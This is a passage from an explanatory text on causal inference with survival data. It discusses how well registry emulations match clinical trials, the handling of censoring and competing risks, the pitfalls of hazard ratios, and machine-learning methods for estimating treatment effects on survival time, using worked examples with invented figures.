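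Petito and colleagues argue that mismatches like those Soni's team found may reflect faulty analysis rather than limits in the data. Their erlotinib result supports this explanation where the fault is an error of timing. But neither drug had a clear effect in older patients, so the emulations did not show that the method can detect a real benefit. The fluorouracil trial's confidence interval is so wide that even the simple analysis's estimate falls inside it. Both treated groups were also small, with 204 of 9,549 eligible patients starting fluorouracil and 62 of 940 starting erlotinib.

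The largest single test of emulation is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the project used insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. Most of the drugs were for diabetes, heart disease, blood clots or lung disease. The team registered each protocol before looking at the results and balanced the groups on more than 100 characteristics.

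For the diabetes trial LEADER, an unadjusted comparison of the claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.57 for cardiovascular events. Adjusting the comparison gave 0.82, close to the trial's 0.87. Overall, the project's results agreed with trials far better than the cancer registry results had.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trials' results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
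| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Same conclusion, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |

The third row uses the standardized difference, which divides the gap between the two results by their combined uncertainty, so an imprecise emulation can pass easily.

Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with insurance claims, and they sorted the imitations into close and less close after seeing the results. Removing one or two outlying trials can lower the overall correlation to 0.44. None of the 32 trials tested whether a cancer treatment lengthens life.

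Predicting the result of a trial that is still running is a tougher test, because nobody can adjust the analysis to match the result. Slides from the *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2026) list seven such predictions. Six of the trials now have results, and the predictions for four of them fell inside the trial's interval. For SOUL, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the raw comparison gave 0.54, the adjusted prediction was 0.85, and the trial's result was 0.86. One of the misses was GRADE, another diabetes trial, where the prediction was 1.01 and the result was 0.79.

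Published emulations by other teams agree less well with trials. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials, 19 of them in cancer. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely imitated the trial. These correlations may be too high, because almost all the emulators already knew the trial's result, only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, and researchers may be less likely to publish an emulation that fails. The review also cites an earlier analysis of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies overestimated the mortality benefit of treatment by about 31% on average.

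### Emulating cancer trials

The review *Emulations of oncology trials using real-world data* (2025) found 13 emulations of cancer trials published through 2022 and judged eight to have a serious risk of bias, mainly from confounding. Individual results vary widely.

*Bridging the gap between oncology clinical trials and real-world data* used German insurance claims to imitate CHAARTED, a trial that added the chemotherapy drug docetaxel to hormone therapy for metastatic prostate cancer. After matching, the hazard ratio for death was 0.71, close to the trial's 0.72. But each group had only 74 patients, and the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.19. Other ways of adjusting the same data gave hazard ratios of up to 0.89, so the close match was partly luck.

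PARSIFAL, a trial comparing two drug combinations for metastatic breast cancer, found a hazard ratio of 1.13 for progression or death. *Missingness in Eligibility Criteria for Target Trial Emulation* (2026) reports a hazard ratio of 1.07 for death alone in an emulation using US health records. The two combinations worked about equally well, so this result is easy to reproduce.

A treatment with a large effect is a better test. In KEYNOTE-189, adding the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer roughly halved the death rate, with a hazard ratio of 0.49. *Oncology Trial Emulation Using Real-World Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) reports that emulations of the trial in two sets of health records gave hazard ratios of 0.89 and 1.18. A doctor who had only these results would have missed a major advance in treating the disease.

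The choice of dataset can matter as much as the method. FLAURA, another lung cancer trial, compared the targeted drug osimertinib with older drugs of the same kind and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.80. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides, a dataset that passed the RCT-DUPLICATE team's quality checks gave 0.78. A second was too small and gave 0.97, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.85. A third had a problem with immortal time and gave 2.93, which would mean osimertinib nearly triples the death rate. The team runs its data checks without looking at outcomes by treatment, so it can reject a dataset before knowing what result it would give. FDA's *Calibrating Real-World Evidence Studies in Oncology Against Randomized Trials* describes ENCORE, a project applying this approach to 12 trials in four cancers.

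### What the successful emulations have in common

Emulations seem to match trials more closely when they compare two active drugs. *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, which covers the first ten RCT-DUPLICATE emulations, found closer agreement when the drugs had similar uses. Insurance claims contain no placebo, so the team substituted a drug that should not affect the outcome. For three diabetes trials, the substitute was much cheaper than the newer drug, and Wang and Schneeweiss expected the people taking it to be poorer in ways that claims do not record. In all three, the newer drug looked better in the claims than in the trial.

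Other evidence seems to contradict this. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and found that whether the trial used a placebo explained little of the disagreement. In the review by Wang and colleagues, the quality of the comparison treatment did not predict agreement either. But RCT-DUPLICATE emulated even the placebo trials by comparing two groups starting a drug, so Heyard and colleagues' finding is weak evidence about comparisons between treated and untreated patients.

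Heyard and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to three other differences.

- **Treatment that starts in hospital.** Insurance claims do not record drugs given there, so the emulation starts at discharge and misses any early effect.
- **Stopping earlier drugs when the trial begins.** Some patients in IMPACT, a trial of a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease, were already taking three drugs. Those assigned to two drugs lost one that may have been helping them. The trial favoured the three-drug inhaler (0.85), but the emulation did not (1.13).
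- **Effects that take a long time to appear.** Patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug before it has had time to work.

Before accounting for these, the differences between trials and emulations varied 1.9 times as much as chance would predict, and afterwards they varied about as much as chance would. The model was chosen from 1,024 candidates using only 29 pairs, so this explanation needs testing on new trials.

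Better timing also helped outside RCT-DUPLICATE. The 2026 review describes a Swedish registry study that imitated the IDEAL trial of when to start dialysis. The study's hazard ratios for death were 0.96 and 0.97, consistent with the trial, whereas conventional analyses of the same question gave results in the opposite direction.

Richer records also seem to help. In the same review, emulations that used registries or linked several sources agreed with trials better than those that used claims or health records alone. Doctors' notes contain some of the missing detail. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to extract it, and reports that the system reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials.

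Only five of the 106 pairs in the review concerned operations, while 99 concerned drugs. The good agreement between registries and trials in diabetes and heart disease offers little reassurance to the woman choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, because fitness affects that choice much more than it affects the choice between two similar tablets.

### When the trial may be the problem

Defenders of registry research point out that trials enrol different patients. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) notes that about one in five cancer patients is ineligible for a large late-stage trial, and that patients in ordinary care often die sooner than trial participants. But worse survival does not by itself mean that a treatment works less well. The same paper cites a study that simulated different entry criteria for lung cancer trials and found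 little change in the hazard ratios. Soni and colleagues also found that registry and trial results agreed no better when the populations matched more closely.

Large mismatches between the patients in an emulation and those in its trial can still matter. The 2026 review describes two emulations using veterans' records in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials. The results of both emulations differed from those of their trials by more than chance would explain.

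Registry studies and trials may also disagree because small trials miss real benefits. Soni and colleagues tested this by looking for analyses that pooled individual patients from several trials. They found seven that addressed the same questions as registry studies whose apparent benefit the original trial had not confirmed. Two agreed with the registry, three still found no difference, and two favoured the opposite treatment. Small trial size also cannot explain why Kumar and colleagues' adjusted registry analyses failed to confirm 19 of the 49 differences that trials did find, since the registry had far more patients.

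Trials can disagree with each other by chance. The emulation of EINSTEIN-PE, a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people with clots in the lungs, gave a hazard ratio of 0.67, while the trial itself found 1.12. But the trial's confidence interval was wide (0.75 to 1.68), and its sister trial in people with clots in the legs had found 0.68.

Researchers may also use a registry to study a different question on purpose, such as how a drug performs when patients often stop taking it. A difference from the trial is then not an error, but they can no longer use the trial to check the registry estimate. The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes imitating a completed trial first, then using the same data and methods to study a new question, such as the drug's effect in another disease. The analyst would correct the new estimate for the difference between the imitation's result and the trial's.

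This assumes that the gap will be similar for the new question, which nobody can test without running the second trial. In one test, the team applied the correction from injected semaglutide to the tablet form. The correction went in one direction when the team weighted patients and in the opposite direction when it matched them. Both corrections were small, but allowing for uncertainty about the gap made the final intervals wide.

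## Censoring and hazard ratios in causal survival analysis

Most comparisons of registries with trials use hazard ratios, which analysts estimate from the patients they could follow. After an analyst has dealt with confounding, patients lost to follow-up may still differ from those who stay, and a hazard ratio can mislead even when it comes from a well-run trial.

### Censoring as a second intervention

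Suppose 100 frail and 100 robust patients enter a study (the figures are invented). One-year survival is 40% for frail patients and 90% for robust ones, so 65% of all 200 would be alive after a year. But half of the frail patients leave on the first day. Of the 150 who remain, 20 frail and 90 robust patients are alive a year later, so the estimated survival is 73%.

The analyst can correct this with inverse probability weighting. Frail patients had a one-in-two chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts twice. That gives 40 frail and 90 robust survivors out of 200, or 65% survival.

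The 65% is what survival would have been if nobody had left, so it is the result of an intervention. A treatment study therefore involves two interventions, one that sets the treatment and one that prevents censoring. In Pearl's notation, the target is P(alive at one year | do(surgery), do(no censoring)).

Estimating survival under either intervention assumes that the records include everything that affects both leaving and survival (no unmeasured confounding) and that some patients of every kind stay (positivity). If the study had not recorded frailty, the 50 people who left might all have died or all have lived, so survival could be anywhere from 55% to 80%. If all 100 frail patients had left, no frail patients would remain to be counted twice in place of those who left.

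An analyst could avoid weights here by estimating survival separately for frail and robust patients and averaging the two estimates, because the study recorded frailty on the first day. But often the reason for leaving the study appears only later, such as when a patient becomes too ill to travel to the clinic. A prediction made at diagnosis cannot use that information, but the analyst can use it to update the weights each month.

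Censoring does not have to be random to be harmless. Many trials stop once a planned number of patients have died, so the date of censoring depends on the deaths. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) explain why the usual methods still work in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*. These methods require that learning of a patient's censoring does not change her hazard, and we learn nothing new about the hazard of a patient who is still alive when the trial ends.

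### Patients who start or switch treatment

Researchers who want to know how patients would fare without a treatment often censor patients when they start it. Doctors tend to start treatment in patients who are getting worse, so this censoring adds bias unless the analyst uses weights.

In an invented example, 1,000 people with the same cholesterol level enter a study. A year later, 400 have high cholesterol, and doctors prescribe statins to 300 of them. Without statins, 30% of people with high cholesterol and 10% of the others would have a heart attack over the following nine years.

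| Cholesterol after a year | People | Still untreated | Heart attacks among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 100 | 30 |
| Normal | 600 | 600 | 60 |

Without statins, 18% of the 1,000 would have a heart attack. If the analyst censors the 300 people on statins and does nothing else, the risk appears to be 90 out of 700, or 13%. Counting each of the 100 untreated people with high cholesterol four times gives the correct 18%. Adjusting for initial cholesterol would not help, because everyone started at the same level.

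The same method applies when patients switch treatments. If some radiotherapy patients later have surgery, an analyst who wants to know the effect of radiotherapy alone can censor them at the operation and give more weight to similar patients who did not switch. As van Geloven and colleagues note, this approach relies on the assumptions needed to estimate the effect of the treatment.

Another approach takes the treatment's effect from trials. *Treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a cardiovascular model by Xu and colleagues that fixes the effect of statins at the value found in trials. This lets the model account for people who start statins later, which QRISK3 does not do. The model can then predict risk without statins even if the records don't show why statins were prescribed. However, it assumes that statins work as well in ordinary patients as in trial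 participants, and it ignores the uncertainty in the trial estimate.

Testing such a prediction is hard because nobody can observe how treated people would have fared without treatment. Xu and colleagues calculated those outcomes by adjusting the recorded ones for the same assumed effect of statins. Sperrin and colleagues point out that this check could not have exposed an error in the assumed effect.

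### Competing causes of death

A man with prostate cancer may die of a heart attack first. This looks like censoring, because nobody can see when the cancer would have killed him. But treating his death as censoring means estimating his risk of dying from cancer if every other cause of death were prevented, and no one could carry out that intervention.

Suppose that 10% of a group of 1,000 elderly men die of prostate cancer each year and 30% die of other causes at the end of each year.

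| | Alive at the start | Die of prostate cancer | Die of other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Year 2 | 600 | 60 | 180 |

Over two years, 160 men (16%) die of prostate cancer. If we count other deaths as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. As with the liver waiting list, this is too high because the method treats men who died of other causes as if they could still die of the cancer.

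Beyersmann and colleagues show that an analyst can count other deaths as censoring and still correctly estimate the cancer hazard, 10% a year in this example. But that hazard alone does not determine a man's probability of dying of the cancer, which also depends on his risk of dying of something else first.

For the same reason, a treatment can change the number of cancer deaths without affecting the cancer. If a heart drug halved the other deaths, 750 men would be alive at the start of the second year instead of 600, and 75 of them would die of prostate cancer that year. The two-year risk of prostate cancer death would rise from 16% to 17.5%. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, distinguish this total effect from the effect in a world without competing deaths, and they consider the second rarely relevant. A newer approach splits a treatment into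 parts. If hormone therapy slowed prostate cancer by one mechanism and harmed the heart by another, researchers could ask what a drug with only the first mechanism would do. Gorfine and Nevo consider this useful only when the parts correspond to something real.

Ignoring time can also make an effective drug look less safe. Beyersmann and colleagues describe trials of vandetanib for thyroid cancer and abiraterone for prostate cancer. Both drugs roughly halved the rate of progression or death, so patients taking them stayed on treatment longer than patients in the control group. This gave them more time to experience side effects, and the manufacturers reported that a significantly larger share of them did. Comparing the rates of side effects per unit of time showed no significant increase.

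For the woman choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, death from any cause is the simplest outcome, since nothing competes with it.

### Causal graphs for events in time

In the causal graphs described so far, each variable has a single value. In survival data, events can happen at any time and influence each other repeatedly. For example, pain may prompt a treatment, which may then ease the pain. *Graphical criteria for the identification of marginal causal effects* (Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues, 2022) uses local independence graphs to handle such data.

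Each node in these graphs can be a process, which is a record over time of whether and when some event has happened. An arrow from one process to another means that the history of the first affects the rate at which the second process's event happens next. If the first has no such effect once the history of everything else on the graph is taken into account, the second process is locally independent of the first and there is no arrow. Arrows can run in both directions between two processes, as they would between pain and treatment.

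An intervention replaces the rate of one process, for instance by starting treatment earlier or giving radiotherapy more often. Røysland and colleagues call a graph causally valid if the intervention leaves the rules for all the other rates unchanged. The analyst can then weight the observed patients to estimate what would happen under the new rate.

The graph also shows which processes an analyst can leave out. Suppose a pharmacy shortage affects only who starts a heart drug, while a change of job affects the heart but not the prescription. The analyst doesn't need to record either, because neither is a confounder.

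Preventing censoring means setting its rate to zero. If a certain kind of patient leaves at a rate of 10% a month, about 55% remain after six months, and each of those gets a weight of exp(0.1 × 6), or 1.8. Very large weights make estimates unstable, so analysts may instead imitate a study in which people still leave, but at a rate unrelated to their health. Røysland and colleagues prove that survival is the same under either intervention.

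Their main point about censoring is that it must be independent causally as well as statistically. Suppose that in the first example, the 50 frail patients who left went to a specialist clinic, which raised their one-year survival from 40% to 73%, the same rate as the people who stayed. Censoring is then statistically independent, and 73% is the correct survival rate for all 200 patients, but only 65% would have lived if nobody had left.

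Røysland and colleagues' example is more mathematical but has the same structure. A hidden factor makes one event more likely and raises the rate of a second, and the first event exactly offsets that increase. They concede that this is an extreme case. In practice, the distinction matters when leaving a study also changes a patient's care, but not when censoring only means that the study has ended, since that cannot affect anyone's health.

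They applied the method to cervical screening, using data from the Cancer Registry of Norway. Some women have an inconclusive smear, followed by a negative test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Norwegian laboratories used several HPV tests between 2005 and 2010. After a negative result from one of them, PreTectProofer, doctors later found serious precancerous changes more often, which suggested that the test missed more disease. But women who had this test also had more follow-up tests, presumably because the manufacturer recommended them, and more testing finds more disease.

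The analysis covered 1,736 women, about half of whom had PreTectProofer. Røysland and colleagues weighted this half to estimate what would have happened if they had been retested at the same rate as the other women. The weighting somewhat reduced the share with detected disease, but it was still significantly higher than in the other group. So the extra follow-up explained only part of the difference, and PreTectProofer probably missed more disease. This conclusion assumes that symptoms did not prompt the extra tests. The women were censored only when the study ended, so censoring needed no weights.

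### How a hazard ratio can mislead in a trial

Suppose a very large trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or to no treatment. Without treatment, half the patients in each group would have a hazard of death of 1.0 a year, and the other half would have a hazard of 0.1 because of an undiscovered trait. The treatment halves every patient's hazard for the rest of her life.

| | Start | Two years | Four years |
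|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of untreated survivors | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| High-risk share of treated survivors | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| Hazard without treatment, per year | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hazard with treatment, per year | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

High-risk patients die sooner without treatment, so after a few years the untreated survivors are mostly low-risk people. The treated survivors include more high-risk patients, whom the treatment has kept alive. Judging by the hazard ratio between the two groups, the treatment seems to have almost stopped working by year four, although it still halves every patient's hazard. The ratio later falls again, to 0.55 at ten years, because few high-risk patients remain in either group.

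*The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, a 2010 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, discusses a trial in which hormone therapy raised women's rate of heart disease in the first year (hazard ratio 1.81) but seemed to lower it from the sixth year on (0.70). Hernán warned that the hormone group had lost its susceptible women faster. In 2015 Odd Aalen and colleagues described the same problem with a causal graph. Treatment and frailty both affect whether a patient survives to year four, so survival to year four is a collider. A hazard includes only people who are still alive, and restricting the comparison to them creates an association between treatment and frailty that randomization had prevented.

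Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, simulated a trial of 20,000 people in which the hazard ratio was 0.51 for the first four years and 1.03 afterwards. Among people with the same underlying frailty, the treatment lowered the hazard throughout, with ratios between 0.33 and 0.80, but most readers would conclude from the trial's hazard ratios that it stopped working after year four.

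A Cox model fitted to such data gives one hazard ratio for the whole follow-up. In the example with the undiscovered trait, that ratio would be about 0.55 if the trial lasted one year and 0.66 if it lasted four. Gorfine and Nevo stress that when the hazard ratio changes over time, the single figure depends on when patients are censored. Two trials of the same treatment in the same population can therefore give different hazard ratios without either being wrong.

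A hazard ratio for a whole population also need not be an average of the ratios in its subgroups. Here the ratio is 0.50 among high-risk patients and 0.50 among low-risk patients, but 0.66 overall. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, point out that non-collapsibility makes many observational hazard ratios incomparable with those from trials. Registry analysts usually adjust for patients' characteristics inside the Cox model, while many trials report an unadjusted ratio. If a registry recorded the hidden trait, its adjusted ratio would be 0.50 and the four-year trial's unadjusted ratio would be 0.66, and both would be correct.

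This could explain some of the disagreement between registries and trials, but probably not much. Weighting patients instead of adjusting inside the model avoids the problem, but the weighted registry analyses by Kumar and colleagues agreed with trials no better than the adjusted ones.

### Is a hazard ratio causal?

Defenders of the hazard ratio accept the arithmetic but argue that the ratio can still be causal. If the ratio is constant over time, it equals the log of the survival probability with treatment divided by the log of the survival probability without it. Randomization makes both probabilities causal, so the ratio is causal too. Martinussen and colleagues agree but consider this interpretation too obscure to be useful.

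The dispute is mainly about hazard ratios that change over time. In *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, Ying and Xu (2023) argue that these are also causal under Pearl's definition. A survival curve under do(treatment) determines the hazard at every moment, and vice versa, so comparing the hazards compares the two interventions. In the preprint *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (early 2026) make a similar argument from a definition in Hernán's own textbook with James Robins. Under that definition, a causal effect can be a comparison of any summary of the outcomes under two treatments.

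Ying and Xu go further and claim that there is no selection bias, because treated and untreated survivors are comparable. But in the table above, 29% of treated survivors and only 14% of untreated survivors are high-risk at two years. Ying and Xu do show that treatment assignment is unrelated to frailty among the people who would survive to a given time with treatment, and also among those who would survive without it, but these are two different groups of people.

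Beyersmann and colleagues defend hazards more cautiously, recommending that researchers compare the whole hazard function under each treatment and not read the ratio at one moment as the treatment's effect at that moment. The published version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper, *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (2026), takes a similar position. A ratio of 0.92 at four years means that the death rate among survivors would be 8% lower if everyone were treated than if no one were, but it does not mean that the treatment lowers any particular survivor's hazard by 8%.

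The two sides are partly answering different questions. The ratio of 0.92 compares two interventions, so a trial can measure it. The question of whether the treatment still works in year four is about people who would reach year four with or without it. Martinussen and colleagues defined a "causal hazard ratio" for those people, but no trial can identify them because each patient receives only one of the two treatments. This makes the question counterfactual in Pearl's terms. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2022) shows that any observed hazard ratio is compatible with every possible value of the causal one.

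Even a causal hazard ratio can mislead. According to *Revisiting Hazard Ratios*, it can exceed 1, which suggests harm, although survival with the treatment is better at every later time. A trial can answer a more practical question by randomly assigning treated patients who are still alive at year four to continue or stop treatment.

This matters more in practice when hidden traits strongly affect survival and the event is common. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials of a treatment that doubled everyone's hazard. When half the patients had a hidden trait that multiplied their hazard by five, a Cox model gave a hazard ratio of about 1.8 instead of 2.0. When the trait multiplied it by ten, the model gave about 1.5. When fewer than 15% of patients had the event, even the stronger trait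 made little difference.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues also simulated the hormone trial, with a true hazard ratio of 1.81 throughout and a trait that multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as the real trial's 1.24, and none gave a late ratio as low as its 0.70. They think the ratio more likely fell because 42% of the women in the hormone group stopped taking the hormones, and perhaps because the harm faded. The late ratio of 0.70 was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14.

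Hidden traits tend to push a hazard ratio towards 1, so they cannot explain a benefit that grows over time. In a trial of 582 lung cancer patients, the immunotherapy drug nivolumab began to outperform chemotherapy only after about six months. Abrahamowicz and colleagues attribute this delay to the time the immune system needs to act on a tumour. They also cite a review of 27 large trials, mostly of cardiovascular events, that found no systematic weakening of hazard ratios over time.

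These results suggest that Hernán's problem is often small, at least for heart disease in fairly healthy people. They are less reassuring about advanced cancer, where most patients die during follow-up and prognosis varies widely.

### Survival differences and restricted mean survival time

Both sides of the debate recommend reporting survival probabilities alongside or instead of hazard ratios. Dumas and Stensrud argue that the difference in survival at a chosen time avoids all the problems above. It compares everyone who started in each group, so it does not select for survivors. It does not assume that the hazard ratio is constant, and the difference for a whole population is always the average of the differences in its subgroups.

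Analysts still need hazards to calculate these figures when some patients are censored, because the Kaplan–Meier method builds the survival curve from estimated hazards. With registry data, an analyst can weight patients for treatment and censoring, draw a survival curve for each treatment, and read off the difference in survival.

Another option is the difference in restricted mean survival time, the average time lived up to a fixed horizon. In the example with the hidden trait, patients live an average of 2.14 of the first four years without treatment and 2.68 years with it, a gain of 6.5 months. This measure uses the whole survival curve up to the horizon, whereas the difference in survival at four years is the same whether patients died in the first month or the last.

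The analyst has to choose the time or horizon, ideally before seeing the results, because the answer can depend on it. An operation may kill some patients in the first weeks and save more in later years, so it looks worse at one year and better at five. Ying and Xu defend the hazard ratio partly because it can detect early harm more readily than restricted mean survival time, and they credit it with the early stopping of the hormone trials.

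Another option is to subtract the hazards instead of dividing them. If a treatment lowers everyone's hazard by the same amount, the treated and untreated survivors remain comparable over time. Here, though, the treatment lowers the hazard by 0.5 a year in high-risk patients and by 0.05 in the others. *Bias of the additive hazard model* concerns the bias that arises when the effect differs between patients.

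The choice of measure also affects who seems to benefit most.

| | Hazard ratio | Gain in four-year survival | Extra time lived within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 0.50 | 12 points (2% to 14%) | 9.0 months |
| Low-risk patients | 0.50 | 15 points (67% to 82%) | 3.9 months |
| Everyone | 0.66 | 13 points (34% to 48%) | 6.5 months |

Treatment has the same hazard ratio in low-risk and high-risk patients. Low-risk patients gain more in four-year survival, but high-risk patients gain more than twice as much time alive within those four years. A hospital that could treat only half of these patients would choose the low-risk half to maximize the number alive at four years, or the high-risk half to add the most time lived over that period.

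## Machine-learning estimates of how much a treatment extends a patient's survival

A hospital that wants to give a scarce treatment to the patients whose lives it would extend the most needs to know how much longer each kind of patient would live with it. Splitting patients into high-risk and low-risk groups gives only a crude answer, because health records hold dozens of characteristics that might matter. Researchers have built many machine-learning methods that use all of these characteristics at once to estimate the added survival time.

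### What the methods estimate

Most of these methods estimate the conditional average treatment effect on restricted mean survival time. This is the average time a treatment adds, up to a fixed horizon, among patients who share the same recorded characteristics. For the woman choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, it is

τ(c) = E[min(T, h) | do(surgery), c] − E[min(T, h) | do(radiotherapy), c]

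where T is survival time, h is the horizon and c is what her doctor knows about her. With a five-year horizon, a patient who lives eight years counts as living five.

Suppose the 1,000 lung patients whose fitness a hospital group recorded lived these average times out of a possible five years (the figures are invented).

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 4.5 years | 3.9 years | 7 months |
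| Frail | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | None |

If fitness is the only confounder, the last column gives the treatment effects. With dozens of characteristics, most rows of the table would be empty, so the analyst needs a model.

Nobody can check the seven-month estimate for a particular fit woman, because she receives only one of the treatments and her survival time with the other never occurs. If she moves away, the registry may not even record her survival time with the treatment she received. An ordinary survival model is easier to test, because researchers can compare its predictions with when patients die. A trial can estimate the average effect in a large group, but very few patients would match her on every characteristic. Researchers therefore mostly test these methods on simulated patients, for whom a computer generates survival times under both treatments.

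### Using survival models to compare treatments

The simplest method, the S-learner, trains a single survival model with the treatment as one of its inputs. The analyst predicts a patient's survival curve with the input set to surgery, then again with it set to radiotherapy. The difference between the areas under the two curves is the estimated gain in survival time. Switching the treatment input this way gave misleading answers with the PREDICT model, and it gives a treatment effect only if the other inputs account for the confounders. Even then, if age and stage predict survival much better than the treatment does, the model may make little use of the treatment and underestimate the gain.

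A T-learner trains separate models on surgical and radiotherapy patients. This prevents the treatment from being ignored, but each model has fewer patients to learn from, and the two models' errors can add up. If the surgery model overestimates fit women's survival by three months and the radiotherapy model underestimates it by three months, the estimated gain from surgery is 13 months instead of seven.

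A matching learner finds past patients who resemble the woman but had the other treatment, and uses their estimated survival to estimate hers under that treatment. This works poorly when close matches are rare, and only 50 of the 650 fit patients in the example had radiotherapy.

All three approaches can use any survival model as their base. Common choices are random survival forests, which average many decision trees, and DeepSurv, a neural-network version of the Cox model.

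### Filling in censored times

Many other effect estimators need a complete outcome for every patient. To use them with survival data, an analyst can first replace each censored time with an estimate of how long the patient lived. In the earlier five-person study, three people died, at years one, three and four, one left at year two, and one was alive at year five. Three common methods estimate the survival time of the person who left, up to the five-year horizon.

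| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Two years, plus the average further time the Kaplan–Meier curve gives people who reach year two | 4.0 years |
| Pseudo-observation | Five times the average for the whole study (3.4), minus four times the average without this person (3.25) | 4.0 years |
| IPCW-T | The average time of death among people who died later | 3.5 years |

The last figure is too low because it leaves out the person who was still alive at year five. None of the three calculations uses the patient's characteristics or treatment, so a frail patient and a fit one who leave at the same time get the same estimate. If surgery lengthens life and most survival times are estimated this way, survival times for surgical and radiotherapy patients will look more alike than they are.

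The analyst then applies a standard estimator to the completed data.

- **Double machine learning** uses one model to predict each patient's survival and another to predict her chance of surgery. It then tests whether patients who had surgery against expectation also lived longer than expected.
- **The X-learner** uses the radiotherapy model to estimate how long each surgical patient would have lived with radiotherapy, and does the reverse for radiotherapy patients. It trains new models on the resulting gains and relies more on those calculated from the larger group's model.
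- **A causal forest** builds many decision trees that split patients where the treatment's effect differs most, instead of where survival differs most. The estimate for a new patient comes from past patients who often end up in the same branches.

### Methods that handle censoring directly

Causal survival forests, which Yifan Cui and colleagues published in 2023, do not require filling in survival times for censored patients. The analyst first estimates each patient's chance of having each treatment, chance of still being under observation at each moment, and expected survival given how long she has already lived. The forest uses these estimates to correct for treatment choice and censoring while estimating how the treatment's effect varies among patients. Unlike the three methods in the table, it bases a censored patient's expected survival on her own characteristics and treatment.

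SurvITE, a neural network that Alicia Curth, Changhee Lee and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, converts each patient's characteristics into a new set of numbers, which two further parts of the network use to predict survival with each treatment. Training penalizes differences in these numbers between surgical and radiotherapy patients, which is meant to make the surgery predictions reliable even for the kinds of patient who mostly had radiotherapy. But if nearly all surgical patients are fit, the network may make the groups look alike by discarding information about fitness, which is the confounder.

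### Doubly robust learners

A doubly robust learner combines a model of survival with a model of treatment choice, and its estimates are right on average if either model is right. In the fitness example, 53% of the 1,000 patients would be alive at five years if all of them had radiotherapy. Only 200 did have it, and of these, 30 of the 50 fit patients and 60 of the 150 frail patients were alive at five years.

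The calculation starts with the survival model's average prediction for all 1,000 patients. It then adds a correction from the 200 who had radiotherapy. For each of them, the correction is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, divided by the estimated chance that such a patient has radiotherapy.

| Survival model | Treatment model | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
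| Ignores fitness | Uses fitness | 45% | +8 points | 53% |
| Uses fitness | Ignores fitness | 53% | 0 | 53% |
| Ignores fitness | Ignores fitness | 45% | 0 | 45% |

In the top row, the survival model predicts 45% for everyone. Among the fit patients who had radiotherapy, 30 lived, which is 7.5 more than predicted. Only one in 13 fit patients had radiotherapy, so weighting multiplies the 7.5 by 13 and adds 97.5 survivors. Among the frail patients who had radiotherapy, 7.5 fewer lived than predicted, which subtracts 17.5 survivors after weighting. The net gain is 80 survivors per 1,000 patients, or eight percentage points.

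In the middle row, the survival model's predictions are right on average for both fit and frail patients, so the errors that the poor weights multiply average to zero in each group. In the bottom row, the errors for fit and frail patients cancel out, leaving the misleading registry figure.

Double robustness protects against a poor model of the recorded characteristics, but not against a missing confounder, so it cannot remove the bias that arises when a registry does not record patients' fitness.

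In practice both models will be slightly wrong, but the error in the estimate is roughly the product of their errors. If the survival model is off by five points and the treatment model's probabilities by a tenth, the estimate is off by only about half a point.

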